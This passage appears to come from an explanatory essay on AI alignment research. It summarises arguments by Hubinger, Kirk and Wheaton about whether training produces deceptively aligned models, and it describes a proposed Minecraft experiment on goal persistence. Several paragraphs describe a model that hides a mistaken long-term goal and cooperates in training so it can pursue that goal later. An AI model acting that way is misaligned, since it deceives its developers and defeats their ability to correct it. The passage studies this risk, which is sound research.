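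Hubinger thinks it more likely that the model comes to understand its developers' wishes better than its own goals reflect them. Training can close this gap by replacing the substitutes with a pointer to the intended goal, or by extending one of the substitutes into the distant future. A model that wants gold coins forever has a reason to do whatever training rewards now, so it immediately uses everything it knows about what the developers want. Hubinger considers the second change easier because it doesn't require an accurate pointer.

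Kirk questions whether a long-term goal is easier for a model to adopt. The model must first be able to represent and plan for the long term, and some substitutes, such as "start wrapping up this task so that I can present it", make no sense outside a single task. If the model already represents what training rewards well, pointing to that representation may be just as easy. The gap between the model's goals and its world model may also never become large, because both use the same concepts and could improve together.

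A related argument concerns the order of events that scheming requires. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton defines a deceptively aligned model as one that has the wrong goal, becomes aware of its situation and then cooperates in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Wheaton discusses four preconditions and argues that two are unlikely. But a model that learns the intended goal first might still not be safe. Once it can plan far ahead, many long-term goals would produce equally good behaviour in training, and a bias towards simplicity could push it from the intended goal to one of those.

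Language models learn a great deal about the world before developers give them any lasting goal. That fits Hubinger's expectation that knowledge comes first, but it may mean that models have few established substitutes for the intended goal that training could turn into long-term goals. Long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks could still create such substitutes, and by then the model would have learned a lot about how developers train it.

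One proposed experiment would test how well a model's earlier goal survives later training. Researchers would train an agent to build houses out of diamonds in the game Minecraft, then reward it only for collecting diamonds while preventing it from building. They would then remove the rewards and see whether it went back to building houses. If it did, the old goal had probably survived, and the agent had learned to collect diamonds as a means to it. One researcher offered ten-to-one odds against the agent going back to building, and another pointed out that it might not do so just because it couldn't reason well enough about means and ends.
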